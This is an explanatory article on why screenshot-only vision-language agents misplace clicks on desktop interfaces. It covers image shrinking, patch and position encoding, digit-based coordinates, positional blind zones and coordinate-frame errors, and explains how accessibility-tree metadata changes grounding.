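# Why vision models that see only a screenshot misplace clicks on desktop interfaces, and what accessibility metadata changes

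## What is GUI grounding, and what does an accessibility tree contain?

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, buttons, menus and fields through which a person operates a program. A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates the same interface by observing the screen, issuing a mouse or keyboard action, and observing the result. The model is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. GUI grounding is finding the place or control on the screen that an instruction refers to. For the instruction "click Save", the agent must locate the Save button precisely enough for a mouse click to land on it.

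An agent can do this by giving coordinates from a screenshot, a setting called screenshot-only. It can also consult the accessibility tree, a structured list of controls that programs expose to assistive software such as screen readers. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a set of computer tasks for testing agents on six platforms, supports both kinds of input. Its main experiments use only screenshots because every platform can produce them, while the tree differs between applications.

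### One click through the agent's loop

Suppose an agent is saving a letter for a user. It has opened the Save dialog and typed a file name, and now only has to click the Save button. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a loop for desktop tasks that illustrates the next step.

The agent receives the user's request and an observation, which may be a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both. The model chooses an action, such as clicking the Save button, and specifies the target by its coordinates or by the identity of a control. Ordinary software then executes the action. In OSWorld, the model writes a line of Python such as click(1044, 626), and a software library turns it into a mouse click. The agent then receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as done or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original OSWorld experiments).

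Xie and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in state *s*ₜ, but the agent sees only an observation *o*ₜ of that state. A screenshot, for example, does not show what is on the disk. The agent's action *a*ₜ then changes the state to *s*ₜ₊₁. "Markov" means that the new state depends only on the current state and the action. At the end, a reward function returns a value between 0 and 1, depending on how far the agent has achieved the goal.

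Choosing an operation and finding its target are different abilities, even if a model produces both in one line of output. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) separated the two abilities on web pages in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. They write an action as a triple (*e*, *o*, *v*): the element, the operation, and any value the operation needs. For the click on Save, *e* is the button, *o* is "click" and *v* is empty. For the earlier step of typing the file name, *e* is the file-name field, *o* is "type" and *v* is the name.

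In their system GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, first described its intended action in words. Simple text processing could recover the operation and the value from that description reasonably well, but identifying the intended element was hard. To measure how much this limited the agent, Zheng and colleagues had people read the descriptions and pick out the elements by hand. With this help the agent completed 51.1% of its tasks on live websites, and the best automatic grounding method still trailed human grounding by 20 to 30%. GPT-4V and these figures are long out of date, but researchers still distinguish between locating an element and the rest of the task. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) tests agents separately on locating a control in a fixed screenshot and on completing a whole task.

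### The definition

For the screenshot-only setting, *GUI-Lens* (2026) has a compact definition:

*G*(*I*, *g*) = *p*

Here *I* is a screenshot *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, *g* is the instruction, and *p* = (*x*, *y*) is a point on that screen. Each test case also has a bounding box *b*, the rectangle that encloses the target control. The model does not receive *b* as input. Its answer is correct if *p* lies inside *b*.

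Under this all-or-nothing rule, a click on the edge of the button scores as well as one in its centre, and a click just outside scores as badly as one on the far side of the screen. *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) spells out two more conventions. An answer that the scoring software cannot read as a point counts as a miss, and if an instruction fits several controls, only a click in the box supplied with the test case counts as correct. A window can have both a Save icon in its toolbar and a Save button in a dialog, so a measured error rate may include some sensible clicks.

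Early approaches to grounding relied on structured metadata from web pages or accessibility interfaces, according to *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Vision-based models typically write the target's coordinates as text instead, such as "x=523, y=217", and generate the digits the same way they generate any other words.

### What the tree contains and who fills it in

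Accessibility interfaces exist because a screen reader needs information about what is on the screen, such as that a certain patch of pixels is a button named Save. According to GNOME, the project behind a widely used Linux desktop, assistive programs used to build their own models of the screen by monitoring operating-system events and exploiting unsupported features. These models broke easily and sometimes worked with only one version of one application. With an accessibility interface, the running application instead supplies the description in a standard form that any assistive program can read.

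Each of the main desktop systems has its own interface:

- **Windows** has UI Automation. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview*, it first appeared in Windows XP, and Microsoft rewrote it for Windows 7. It serves automated test scripts as well as screen readers, so software other than assistive tools was reading the tree long before AI agents did.
- **macOS** has an accessibility interface that developers often shorten to AX. Apple's *Accessibility Programming Guide for OS X* dates its architecture to OS X 10.2 and gives the screen reader VoiceOver as an example of a program that uses it.
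- **Linux** desktops such as GNOME have AT-SPI, the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface. Programs use it to pass their contents to screen readers such as Orca over D-Bus, a message channel between programs, as the freedesktop.org page *AT-SPI2* explains. Ubuntu's *AT-SPI DBus XML interfaces* lists separate interfaces for text, tables, values, actions and more.

The description is a tree because controls sit inside other controls. On Windows, the root is the desktop and its children are the application windows. These contain menus, toolbars and list boxes, which contain their own items. The tree can contain thousands of elements, according to Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview*. Windows builds parts of it only when a program asks for them, and its structure changes as elements appear, move and disappear. A program can read the whole tree, called the "raw view", or a filtered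 version. The "control view" leaves out panels used only for layout and keeps elements that inform the user or allow an action. The narrower "content view" keeps the actual information, such as the values in a drop-down list.

The accessibility metadata in the tree can include each control's name, type, state, position and the operations it allows. This metadata is useful partly because it is uniform. Windows toolkits store a button's text under different labels ("Content" in one, "Caption" in another), and UI Automation maps them all to a single property, Name. Every control has exactly one type, such as button or check box, but may support several sets of operations. A combo box, for example, can expand and collapse, and also lets the user select an item.

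Application developers don't have to supply most of this information themselves. Microsoft provides a provider, the component that reports on a control, for every standard control in its three main toolkits, according to its *UI Automation Providers Overview*. Developers who create a custom control must also write its provider. Apple and GNOME divide the work in much the same way. The completeness of an application's accessibility tree therefore depends on its developers.

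The relevant part of the tree for the Save dialog might look like this invented extract, which has an ID added to each control. The screen is 1920 by 1080 pixels, and positions are measured from its top left corner.

| ID | Name | Type | State | Box (left, top, right, bottom) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File name | Edit field | Contains "letter" | 760, 520, 1176, 548 | Set text |
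| 2 | Save as type | Combo box | Collapsed | 760, 560, 1176, 588 | Expand, select |
| 3 | Keep a backup | Check box | Unchecked | 760, 616, 900, 636 | Toggle |
| 4 | Save | Button | Enabled | 1004, 612, 1084, 640 | Press |
| 5 | Cancel | Button | Enabled | 1096, 612, 1176, 640 | Press |

### The same click by two routes

A model that works only from the screenshot sees an image in which the Save button measures 80 by 28 pixels, about a thousandth of the screen's area. Some models give the click position in absolute pixels. Li Chen and colleagues train a model that instead writes a whole number from 0 to 1000 for each axis, and software rescales these numbers to the size of the screen. On this screen, one unit is 1.92 pixels across and 1.08 pixels down. If the model writes (544, 580), the pointer goes to about pixel (1044, 626), which is inside the button, and the click saves the letter.

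If the model outputs (544, 600) instead, the pointer lands 648 pixels from the top of the screen, eight pixels below the button, and nothing happens. If it outputs (575, 580), the pointer lands 1104 pixels from the left, inside Cancel. That error is about 3% of the screen's width, and it cancels the action the user requested.

Now give the model the extract and ask for an element ID. It answers "4". Software looks up the box of control 4 and computes the centre:

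*x* = (1004 + 1084) / 2 = 1044

*y* = (612 + 640) / 2 = 626

The click is the same, but the model has not written any coordinates. It can still choose the wrong element, such as 5, or 2, whose name also begins with "Save". But if the tree has the correct bounding box for the button the model chose, the click cannot land eight pixels below it.

Some agents don't use the pointer, because accessibility interfaces let a program operate a control as well as read information about it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, built an agent interface that can send an action directly to a control. They contrast it with an early OSWorld set-up in which the model picked a numbered control and software converted the number back into coordinates.

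The element-ID route changes both the model's input and its output. The input now includes element names, types and exact positions as text, and the model picks one of five rows instead of one of about a million points on a grid. When a model does better with the tree, either change could be responsible.

*GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Word, Excel and PowerPoint with and without accessibility metadata. Without it, a model gets the plain screenshot and answers in pixel coordinates. With it, the model gets a list of controls, a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn around them (a format called Set-of-Mark), and instructions to answer with an element's ID and name. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects the combined effect of the list, the boxes and the answer format. To isolate the effect of the list's information, an experimenter could provide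 the same list and still require coordinates. Real lists are also much longer than five rows. The screenshots in this benchmark average about 165 annotated elements, and those from Excel about 410.

### Three kinds of score

**Grounding accuracy** is the share of test cases in which the point falls inside the target's box. For *N* cases,

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1{*p*ᵢ ∈ *b*ᵢ}

where the term in braces counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. In the version that Mu and colleagues use, the model receives the screenshot and a statement of what the agent means to do at this step. The decision to click Save is already in the question, and only the location is missing.

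**Step accuracy** also measures whether the model chooses the right action. The model receives the user's whole request and the current screen, and must produce the next action. Mu and colleagues divide that action into a function (such as click), its arguments (such as the point) and a status flag that marks the task as continuing or finished. A step counts as correct only if all three match a recorded reference. A click may land anywhere in the reference box, but typed text has to match exactly. Step accuracy can therefore be low even when the model's aim is good, because a click on the right button still fails if the status flag is wrong.

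It also penalises any good action that differs from the reference. In many dialogs, pressing Enter does the same thing as clicking Save, so an agent that pressed Enter would save the letter but still fail the step.

**Task success rate** avoids this problem by checking only the result after the agent has finished. Shen and colleagues write it as *R*(τ) = *g*(*s*_T), where *R* is the score of a run τ and *g* is a task-specific program that checks only the final state *s*_T. For the letter, that program would look for the file and check its contents. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions for the 369 tasks in OSWorld. Pressing Enter scores the same as clicking the button, and a misclick that the agent notices and repairs does not lower the score unless the agent runs out of steps. However, a failed task does not show whether the agent misplaced a click, made a bad plan or did not know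 how to use the application.

A benchmark based on recordings cannot check a task's final state, so it has to score the task by its steps. Zheng and colleagues count a task on their recorded websites as successful only if every step is right. They considered this too strict because it does not let an agent explore or correct a mistake, so they took their whole-task scores from live websites instead.

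## Why does a model that recognises a button still click in the wrong place?

A model can lose a good deal of detail about a button's appearance and position and still name it correctly. For example, a disk icon remains recognisable when it is blurred, halved in size or moved ten pixels to the left. But a click that lands ten pixels too far left may miss the button.

Four steps turn a screenshot into a click. Software shrinks the screenshot to fit a size limit. The model then cuts it into patches, attaches a position code to each patch, and writes the click coordinates as text. Some of these steps lose information about position, while others keep it in a form the model has to learn to convert.

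### Shrinking the screenshot

Models divide images into tokens, as they do text, and each extra token makes processing slower and more expensive, so model makers cap the size of an image. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation gives two sets of limits for its Claude models. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens, each covering a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. All other Claude models accept up to 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 tokens.

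According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the token limit takes effect before the edge limit for nearly all screenshots. Under the lower limits, a screenshot of a 3840 by 2160 display shrinks to 1456 by 819 pixels, although the edge limit alone would allow 1568 by 882.

On that display, a click aimed at the centre of a toolbar icon 20 pixels across can land up to 10 pixels to either side and still hit the icon.

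| | Claude 4.7 and later | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot after shrinking | 2576 × 1449 | 1456 × 819 |
| Screen pixels per image pixel | 1.49 | 2.64 |
| Width of the icon in the image | 13.4 pixels | 7.6 pixels |
| Share of one patch that the icon fills | 23% | 7% |
| A 5-pixel error in the image, on the real screen | 7.5 pixels (hit) | 13.2 pixels (miss) |

The same five-pixel error lands on the icon under one limit and misses it under the other. The 1456-pixel version also keeps only about one in seven of the original pixels, so the model has less detail to tell similar icons apart.

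Developers can't always avoid this step by sending the full image. Anthropic's computer-use tool rejects screenshots above the limit, so the developer's own program has to shrink them and then scale the model's coordinates back up. If the scale factor is wrong, the fault is in that program, not in the model. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls shrinking screenshots in advance "the single highest impact optimization". It explains that an oversized image would otherwise be shrunk on the way to the model, which would then click based on a degraded version while the program expected coordinates for the original.

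OpenAI allows larger images. Its *Image input token and cost calculator* counts a 6000 by 6000 image for GPT-5.6 as 35,344 patches at the "original" level of detail, which is over the limit of 30,000, and as 2,500 patches at the "high" level. The first count implies patches 32 pixels wide, since 6000 / 32 rounds up to 188 and 188 × 188 = 35,344. At that patch size, a 3840 by 2160 screenshot needs 8,160 patches and could be processed at full size. OpenAI recommends "high" only for tasks that need neither the original resolution nor precise coordinates.

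Shrinking a screenshot can make a model miss small targets. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares grounding models trained at Microsoft with images of different sizes. The models divide each screenshot into large squares, which are 336 pixels wide in the smaller of the two base models. Six of these squares cover 1008 by 672 pixels, and fifteen cover 1680 by 1008. Going from six squares to fifteen raised accuracy from 14.6% to 27.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 grounding tasks from 23 professional desktop applications. The average target in that set covers 0.07% of the screen, which on a 3840 by 2160 display is a square about 76 pixels wide. The same change added half a point on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-V2, an older benchmark that does not need high resolution.

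Lost detail would produce this pattern, but fifteen squares also give the model more tokens to compute with. Zhang and colleagues found little further benefit from adding tokens beyond roughly 2,000 image tokens.

In another experiment, they shrank the training screenshots by random amounts and pasted them onto a white canvas so that the model practised on tiny controls. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 32.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro and barely changed on the easier sets. The training method added no detail to the test images, so some misses that seem to result from blur must come from a lack of practice with small targets.

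In *SCREENHAYSTACK*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted icons of different sizes into screenshots of 3360 by 1924 pixels and asked UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model trained to operate interfaces, to click them. The model failed across the whole screen when the icons were 20 by 20 pixels, and succeeded almost everywhere when they were much larger. Li and colleagues warn that, with very small icons, a model may repeat one coordinate wherever the icon is, or answer that no such icon is visible. At that size, the model has failed to recognise the icon as well as to aim at it.

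Shrinking the screenshot is the best-supported cause. Model makers document it, the arithmetic is simple, and accuracy on small targets changes when researchers resize the image or the target.

### Cutting the image into patches

The model turns each patch into one vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch contains. With the Claude figures above, a 28-pixel patch covers a square about 42 or 74 pixels wide on the real screen, depending on the limit. The position code gives only the patch's row and column, so the model has to recover the icon's position within the patch from the vector.

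By a rough calculation, a model that always identified the right patch and clicked on its centre would hit the 20-pixel icon about 23% of the time under the higher limit and 7% under the lower one. This assumes that icons fall at random positions within patches.

A model can hit a target smaller than one of its image patches. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, works with 32-pixel patches. Li and colleagues tested its 8-billion-parameter version on synthetic targets, two thirds of them only 24 pixels wide, and their figures imply that it hit about 92% overall. The targets were conspicuous shapes such as a red star, so the result doesn't carry over to a crowded toolbar.

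They also checked whether targets near the edge of a patch are harder to hit, as they should be if splitting an icon between patches causes misses. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model hit 49.0% of targets within 8 pixels of a patch boundary and 54.1% of those farther away. The 32-billion-parameter version did slightly better near boundaries, at 53.4% against 52.5%. The idea that models miss icons because patch boundaries split them remains a conjecture.

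The order of the input has a clearer effect. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if the screenshot comes first, the model cannot use the instruction to focus on the relevant part of the image as it processes the patches. When Zhang and colleagues put the instruction first, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 14.6% to 18.7% with six squares and from 27.7% to 30.6% with fifteen. The pixels and patches were the same in both conditions, so with the screenshot first, the model had received some of the detail needed for aiming but had not used it.

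### Encoding where each patch came from

The documentation of commercial models describes image shrinking and patches but no other internal details. Researchers have learned about position codes from open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because they can examine the internals of those models.

Many of these models use rotary position embedding. It splits a vector of *d* numbers into pairs and rotates pair *j* by the angle *m*θⱼ, where *m* is the position and

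θⱼ = *b*^(−2*j*/*d*)

with *b* a fixed constant. Pairs with a small *j* rotate quickly from one position to the next, so they separate neighbouring patches. Pairs with a large *j* rotate slowly and separate distant ones, rather as the hour hand of a clock separates morning from afternoon.

A model has to encode both the row and the column of each image patch. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which also handle video, assign the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions in their position code to time, the middle ones to height and the slow ones to width. Wang and colleagues suspected that this allocation blurs positions, so they alternated the pairs among the axes to give each one both fast and slow pairs. They trained otherwise similar models from scratch and tested them on ScreenSpot-Pro. The model that numbered all patches in a single sequence scored 26.8%, the one with separate codes for rows and columns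 scored 29.2%, and the one that also distributed the pairs evenly scored 29.4%. The last gain is about three more hits in 1,581 tasks, so the uneven allocation explains very little.

A larger gap is that none of these codes contains a pixel number. To write "1044", the model has to learn how a pattern of rotations corresponds to a string of digits, and it learns this only for the screen sizes in its training data. Wang and colleagues' other proposal supplies the correspondence directly, with extra tokens called RULER tokens. Each one has a pixel number as its text and the position code of the patch that starts at that pixel.

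With 28-pixel patches and a marker at every eighth patch, the markers are numbered 0, 224, 448, 672, 896 and so on. To click the Save button from the earlier example, centred at *x* = 1044, the model can find the marker at or before the button's patch, copy its number, 896, and add 148. The amount to add never exceeds 224, however large the screen is. The same markers work for both axes because the patches are square, and even on an 8K screen they make up well under 1% of the image tokens.

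| Test on ScreenSpot-Pro | Without RULER tokens | With RULER tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained further on web screenshots | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| Model trained from scratch, evenly dealt position codes | 29.4% | 32.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives a rise from 31.1% to 37.2%, but 31.1% is a different model's score.) On the two older ScreenSpot sets, which have smaller screens, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 1.1 points. If the explanation is right, gains should be larger on screens beyond the training resolution, and they were in both kinds of training.

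If the markers help by reducing the arithmetic, closer markers should help more, but changing the spacing made no consistent difference. Nearly 63% of the clicks still missed with the markers in place. Converting codes into pixel numbers is a real difficulty, but it is only a modest part of the problem.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, took the opposite approach and destroyed the position codes. They shuffled the codes among the patches of ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots, left the contents of the patches alone, and asked two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL for coordinates. A person who had lost all sense of position might guess at random. The models' answers bunched together. Measured as a share of the screen's diagonal, the average distance between answers was 0.16, against 0.40 to 0.44 with the codes intact. Random points on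 a 16:9 screen would be about 0.36 apart. (Tao and colleagues compare their result with 0.52, which is the average for a square measured against its side. Their conclusion survives the correction.)

The answers clustered around a few numbers. With shuffled codes, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 1024 most often, followed by 1234 and 567, which look like placeholder digits. The number 1024 was also common in normal use. It appeared 397 times in the 3-billion-parameter model's ordinary answers, while the next most common number, 1056, appeared 82 times. In one PowerPoint screenshot, the target was at *x* = 659 and the model answered 1024.

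Tao and colleagues used the shuffled runs to correct the normal one. For each candidate digit *v* they computed

*s*(*v*) = log *p*_A(*v*) − α log *p*_B(*v*)

where *p*_A is the digit's probability in the normal run, *p*_B its probability when the codes are shuffled, and α the strength of the correction. Digits that the model favours without any sense of position lose ground. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 13.3% for the smaller model and from 18.5% to 19.1% for the larger.

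The shuffling experiment shows that these models fall back on default answers when information about position is missing. The repeated coordinates that Li and colleagues describe for very small icons look like the same behaviour with a different trigger. High resolution alone may also weaken the position codes enough to bring out the defaults, but this is less certain. Tao and colleagues infer it from a similar clustering of errors on large screenshots. Their correction brought only small gains, perhaps because the defaults cause few of the misses or because the method removes only part of their influence.

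### Writing the coordinates as digits

Most language models write a number one digit at a time, so 544 takes three tokens. When a model gives coordinates in pixels, an error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click 100 pixels, while the same error in the units digit moves it one pixel. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) estimates how much to trust a click by measuring the model's uncertainty at each digit and giving the hundreds digit 100 times the weight of the units digit.

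Ordinary training does not directly reward a model for predicting a position close to the target. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the Save button is at 544 on a horizontal scale from 0 to 1000, and the model gives the first digit, 5, a probability of 0.9. The loss for that digit is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, regardless of which tokens get the other 0.1. If it goes to 4, the model will occasionally answer 444, which is 192 pixels away on a screen 1920 pixels wide. If it goes to 9, the wrong answer will be 944, which is 768 pixels away, but the loss is the same. Zhang and colleagues also point out that going from 18 to 19 changes one digit while going from 19 to 20 changes two, although the steps are equally long.

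*MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical software, attributes many grounding errors to this mismatch between continuous positions and separate tokens. It gives a plausible argument but no experimental evidence, and most of the experiments Zhang and colleagues ran on the question went against it.

The first change to the loss gave partial credit to neighbouring digits, so that 4 and 6 counted as nearly right when the answer was 5. With 50,000 training examples, this raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 from 52.3% to as much as 60.1%. With a million examples and larger batches, the advantage disappeared (84.2% without the change, 84.3% at best with it). Weighting the digits by their place also helped in small training runs but not in large ones. Raising the weight of the hundreds digit above that of ordinary text made the models worse, because they stopped producing answers in a readable format.

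So a model can learn that 543 is close to 544 without a loss function that builds this in, provided it gets enough examples. But Zhang and colleagues report these tests only on ScreenSpot-V2 and 211 cases from Windows software, not on ScreenSpot-Pro. On a 3840-pixel screen, a 20-pixel icon is about five units wide on the scale from 0 to 1000, so an error of a few units can make a click miss the icon, though it rarely matters on a large button.

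If digits are an awkward way to write a position, new tokens could replace them. Giving every point on a 1000 by 1000 grid its own token would require a million new tokens, so Zhang and colleagues added 1,000, one for each value on an axis, and wrote each position as two tokens. They trained on 5 million examples and tried five ways of setting the new tokens' starting values.

| How the new tokens started | Accuracy on the 211 Windows cases |
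|---|---|
| Random values resembling all existing tokens | 81.7% |
| Random values resembling the digit tokens | 83.2% |
| Average of the digit tokens | 74.6% |
| Copy of the number's leading digit | 12.6% |
| Values learned first, with the rest of the model frozen | 82.3% |
| No new tokens: plain digits | 88.9% |

Plain digits performed best in every comparison. They beat the best alternative by only about 12 cases out of 211, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but training with the new tokens was also slow and unstable. Zhang and colleagues think that adding so many untrained tokens disturbs what the model has already learned. With digits, the model can use what it learned about numbers from ordinary text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models trained with coordinate tokens from the start. For someone adapting an existing model, it leaves no good reason to replace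 digits with special tokens.

Other researchers are still working on alternatives. *R-VLM* (2025) weights the training loss by how much the predicted box overlaps the true one, or by distance when the answer is a point. *GUI-PRISM* (2026) adds separate outputs that assign *x* and *y* to bins, and trains them with cross-entropy, the same kind of loss used for digits. In its plain form, this loss treats a neighbouring bin as no better than a distant one.

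### Regions of the screen where models fail

These steps apply to every part of the screen, so if they were the whole explanation, we might expect a model to find a given icon about equally well wherever it appeared. Li and colleagues tested this by moving synthetic targets around.

One experiment used ten screenshots of 3360 by 1924 pixels and three kinds of target: a plain icon, an icon with a label, and an icon with text inside it. The researchers placed each target in every cell of a 40 by 40 grid on each screenshot, always with the same instruction for a given target. This made 48,000 trials, or 30 per cell. They then mapped each model's accuracy across the grid and called the regions of low accuracy "blind zones".

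Every model had weak areas of the screen, but in different places. Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle, GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were less reliable towards the right, and UI-Venus-Ground-7B had a narrow, weak vertical strip. To test whether these areas also mattered in real software, Li and colleagues marked the weakest fifth of each model's reliability map and compared results for ScreenSpot-Pro targets inside and outside it.

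| Model | Synthetic targets: whole grid | Synthetic targets: share of cells below 80% | Synthetic targets: accuracy in those cells | ScreenSpot-Pro: outside weakest fifth | ScreenSpot-Pro: inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 8% | 71% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 46% | 19% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 79% | 46% | 67% | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73% | 63% | 65% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
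| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 86% | 22% | 47% | 50.7% | 41.9% |

The whole-grid figures follow from the other numbers Li and colleagues report. Qwen3-VL-8B was tested on smaller targets than the other models, which makes its lead over the larger Qwen model more surprising.

The share of weak cells can mislead, because 30 trials per cell is a small number. A model that was equally good everywhere, with GTA1-7B's average of 79%, would fall below 80% in nearly half of its cells by chance. Qwen3-VL-32B's results vary far more than chance would produce, since it hit 19% of the targets in its weak cells and about 96% in the others. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for UI-Venus on ten new screenshots, the two maps of the weakest fifth of cells overlapped by 82%.

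The comparison on real software also overstates the effect somewhat. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between targets inside and outside its weak zone is 16 points overall, but only 10 points among icons and 7 among text targets. The overall gap is larger because icons, which are harder for this model everywhere, make up about half of the targets inside the zone and about a third of those outside.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the real targets. They slid each ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot sideways or up and down, so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. This changed the target's position but left the target and its surroundings almost the same. Moving targets into a model's weak zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that kept a target on the same side of the zone's boundary changed accuracy by less than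 one point. These results are strong evidence that position itself affects accuracy.

The cause of the weak zones is harder to establish. Li and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-VL-8B's coordinates drift in a constant direction. On a scale where 1 means that all errors point the same way, errors inside the weak zones scored 0.13 and errors outside scored 0.25, so a constant offset is not the cause. The test does not rule out the favourite numbers that Tao and colleagues found, because errors towards a single point on the screen would also differ in direction depending on where each target was. Uneven position codes are an unlikely explanation, at least for the Qwen models, because Qwen3-VL distributes its rotation pairs evenly and still has weak zones.

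The most likely cause is the training data. Li and colleagues trained two models on synthetic examples that left out all targets in certain regions. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 94% to 95% on a test covering the full screen when the training data lacked a range of horizontal or vertical positions, but only 77% when it lacked a two-dimensional patch of the screen. Phi-3.5-Vision, a smaller model, scored 77% and 79% with gaps along a single axis and 54% with the patch missing. A model can apparently combine what it has learned about columns and rows separately, but has trouble in a region where it has had no practice.

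Real training sets have gaps in where targets appear on the screen. Zhang and colleagues found that several collections made from web pages contain almost no targets on the right-hand side, because designers tend to put sidebars on the left and leave the right for the scroll bar. They resampled their own web data to cover the screen evenly, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 31.5% to 33.1%, with slight losses on two easier test sets. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 101,000 real examples plus 23,392 altered copies. The model scored 61.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro when the copies moved targets into its weak zones, and 60.4% when they moved targets at random. Both results suggest that filling gaps in target position improves accuracy, but the effects are small.

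Missing coverage can therefore produce weak zones, but nobody has shown that it produced those in these five models, whose makers mostly trained them on private or mixed data. The weakness of GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the right is consistent with how web designers usually lay out pages. The band across the middle of Qwen3-VL-32B's map has no obvious explanation, and Li and colleagues leave open whether image resizing, position encoding or the way the model writes coordinates contributes to it.

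## What kinds of errors do screenshot-only models make?

Where a missed click lands suggests what went wrong. The table gives an example of each of five kinds of error in the Save dialog from the first section. The screen is 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the Save button spans x = 1004 to 1084 and y = 612 to 640.

| Error | Model's answer | Where the click goes |
|---|---|---|
| Point off the screen | (2088, 1252) | Nowhere, or to the screen's edge |
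| Wrong coordinate frame | (544, 580), on a scale from 0 to 1000 that the software reads as pixels | Left of every control in the dialog |
| Near miss | (1044, 648) | Eight pixels below Save |
| Wrong but similar control | (968, 574) | The "Save as type" box |
| Default answer | (0, 0) | The top left corner, whatever the instruction |

These kinds overlap. A mix-up of frames can send a point off the screen, and a near miss can land on a neighbouring control.

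### Two meanings of "out of bounds"

An "out-of-bounds" click can be outside the screen or outside the target's bounding box. Software can detect a click outside the screen without knowing the target, by comparing the point with the screen's width and height. A click outside the target's box is a miss, and software can detect it only if it knows the correct answer. All five clicks in the table are outside the target's box, but only the first is outside the screen.

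Suppose a benchmark reports that 80% of a model's clicks were out of bounds. If that means outside the screen, a developer should look for a wrong scale factor. If it means outside the target's box, the model's accuracy is 20%, and the figure doesn't show why the clicks missed. Software could move each off-screen point to the nearest edge, but that wouldn't necessarily put it on the target. For example, (2088, 1252) would become (1919, 1079), which is still far from Save.

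In their error table for GUI-360°, Mu and colleagues use the same label for out-of-bounds coordinates and, when the model has metadata, for wrong element choices, so "out of bounds" probably means outside the target's box.

When the software handles coordinates correctly, only a minority of misses seem to land off-screen. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined where ten open models' wrong clicks landed across five datasets. On average, 74% to 88% of them hit another control, depending on the dataset, so at most about a quarter could have been off-screen.

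### A correct answer in the wrong frame

A coordinate frame sets the zero point and the length of one unit. An agent may use several frames: the full screenshot, the smaller copy that the model receives, a scale from 0 to 1000, and the units in which the operating system places the pointer. On a display scaled to 200%, for example, a screenshot can be 3840 pixels wide while horizontal pointer positions only go up to 1920.

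In every row of the next table, the model correctly locates the exact centre of the Save button, but the software uses the model's coordinates as pointer positions without converting them.

| Frame of the model's answer | Correct answer in that frame | Result without conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of 1920 by 1080 | (1044, 626) | Hit |
| Copy shrunk to 1456 by 819 | (792, 475) | Miss, 45 pixels above the file-name field |
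| Scale from 0 to 1000 | (544, 580) | Miss, left of the dialog's controls |
| Screenshot of 3840 by 2160 on a display scaled to 200% | (2088, 1252) | Miss, off the screen |

Multiplying by 1920/1456 fixes the second row, turning 792 back into 1044. Without this correction, every click lands about 24% too close to the top left corner. The click would still hit a button of this size if the button's centre were within about 165 pixels of the left edge and 58 pixels of the top, so a developer who tried the agent only on a menu in that corner could miss the fault. In the last row, every target outside the top left quarter of the screen produces an off-screen point.

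Desktop agents commonly confuse screenshot pixels, pixels on scaled displays and global screen coordinates, according to Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) in *TACTILE*, which presents a set of tools for these agents. They don't say how common the error is, but Jahin and Parvez (2026) give figures from their own tests in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 returned coordinates for a shrunken copy of the screenshot, and the researchers had to rescale 1,297 of Claude's 1,581 answers and about 1,500 of GPT-5's. Before rescaling, all of these answers missed their targets.

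Part of this problem comes from the program that sends the image and executes the click. The model receives the shrunken image and may have no way to determine the original size, but the program can keep track of both sizes. Jahin and Parvez corrected the problem without changing either model by having their program shrink each image to a known size before sending it, then scale the returned coordinates back up.

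The model can also contribute to the error by not using the requested coordinate system. Jahin and Parvez asked every model for pixel coordinates but still needed software to interpret answers from model families that use scales from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1000. Converting the coordinates doesn't correct every click. In their example, GPT-5 answered (662, 541) for a target in a 3840 by 2160 image. Multiplying by 3.75, which would correct for the image being shrunk to 1024 pixels wide, still leaves the point outside the target's box by about 370 pixels horizontally and 411 vertically.

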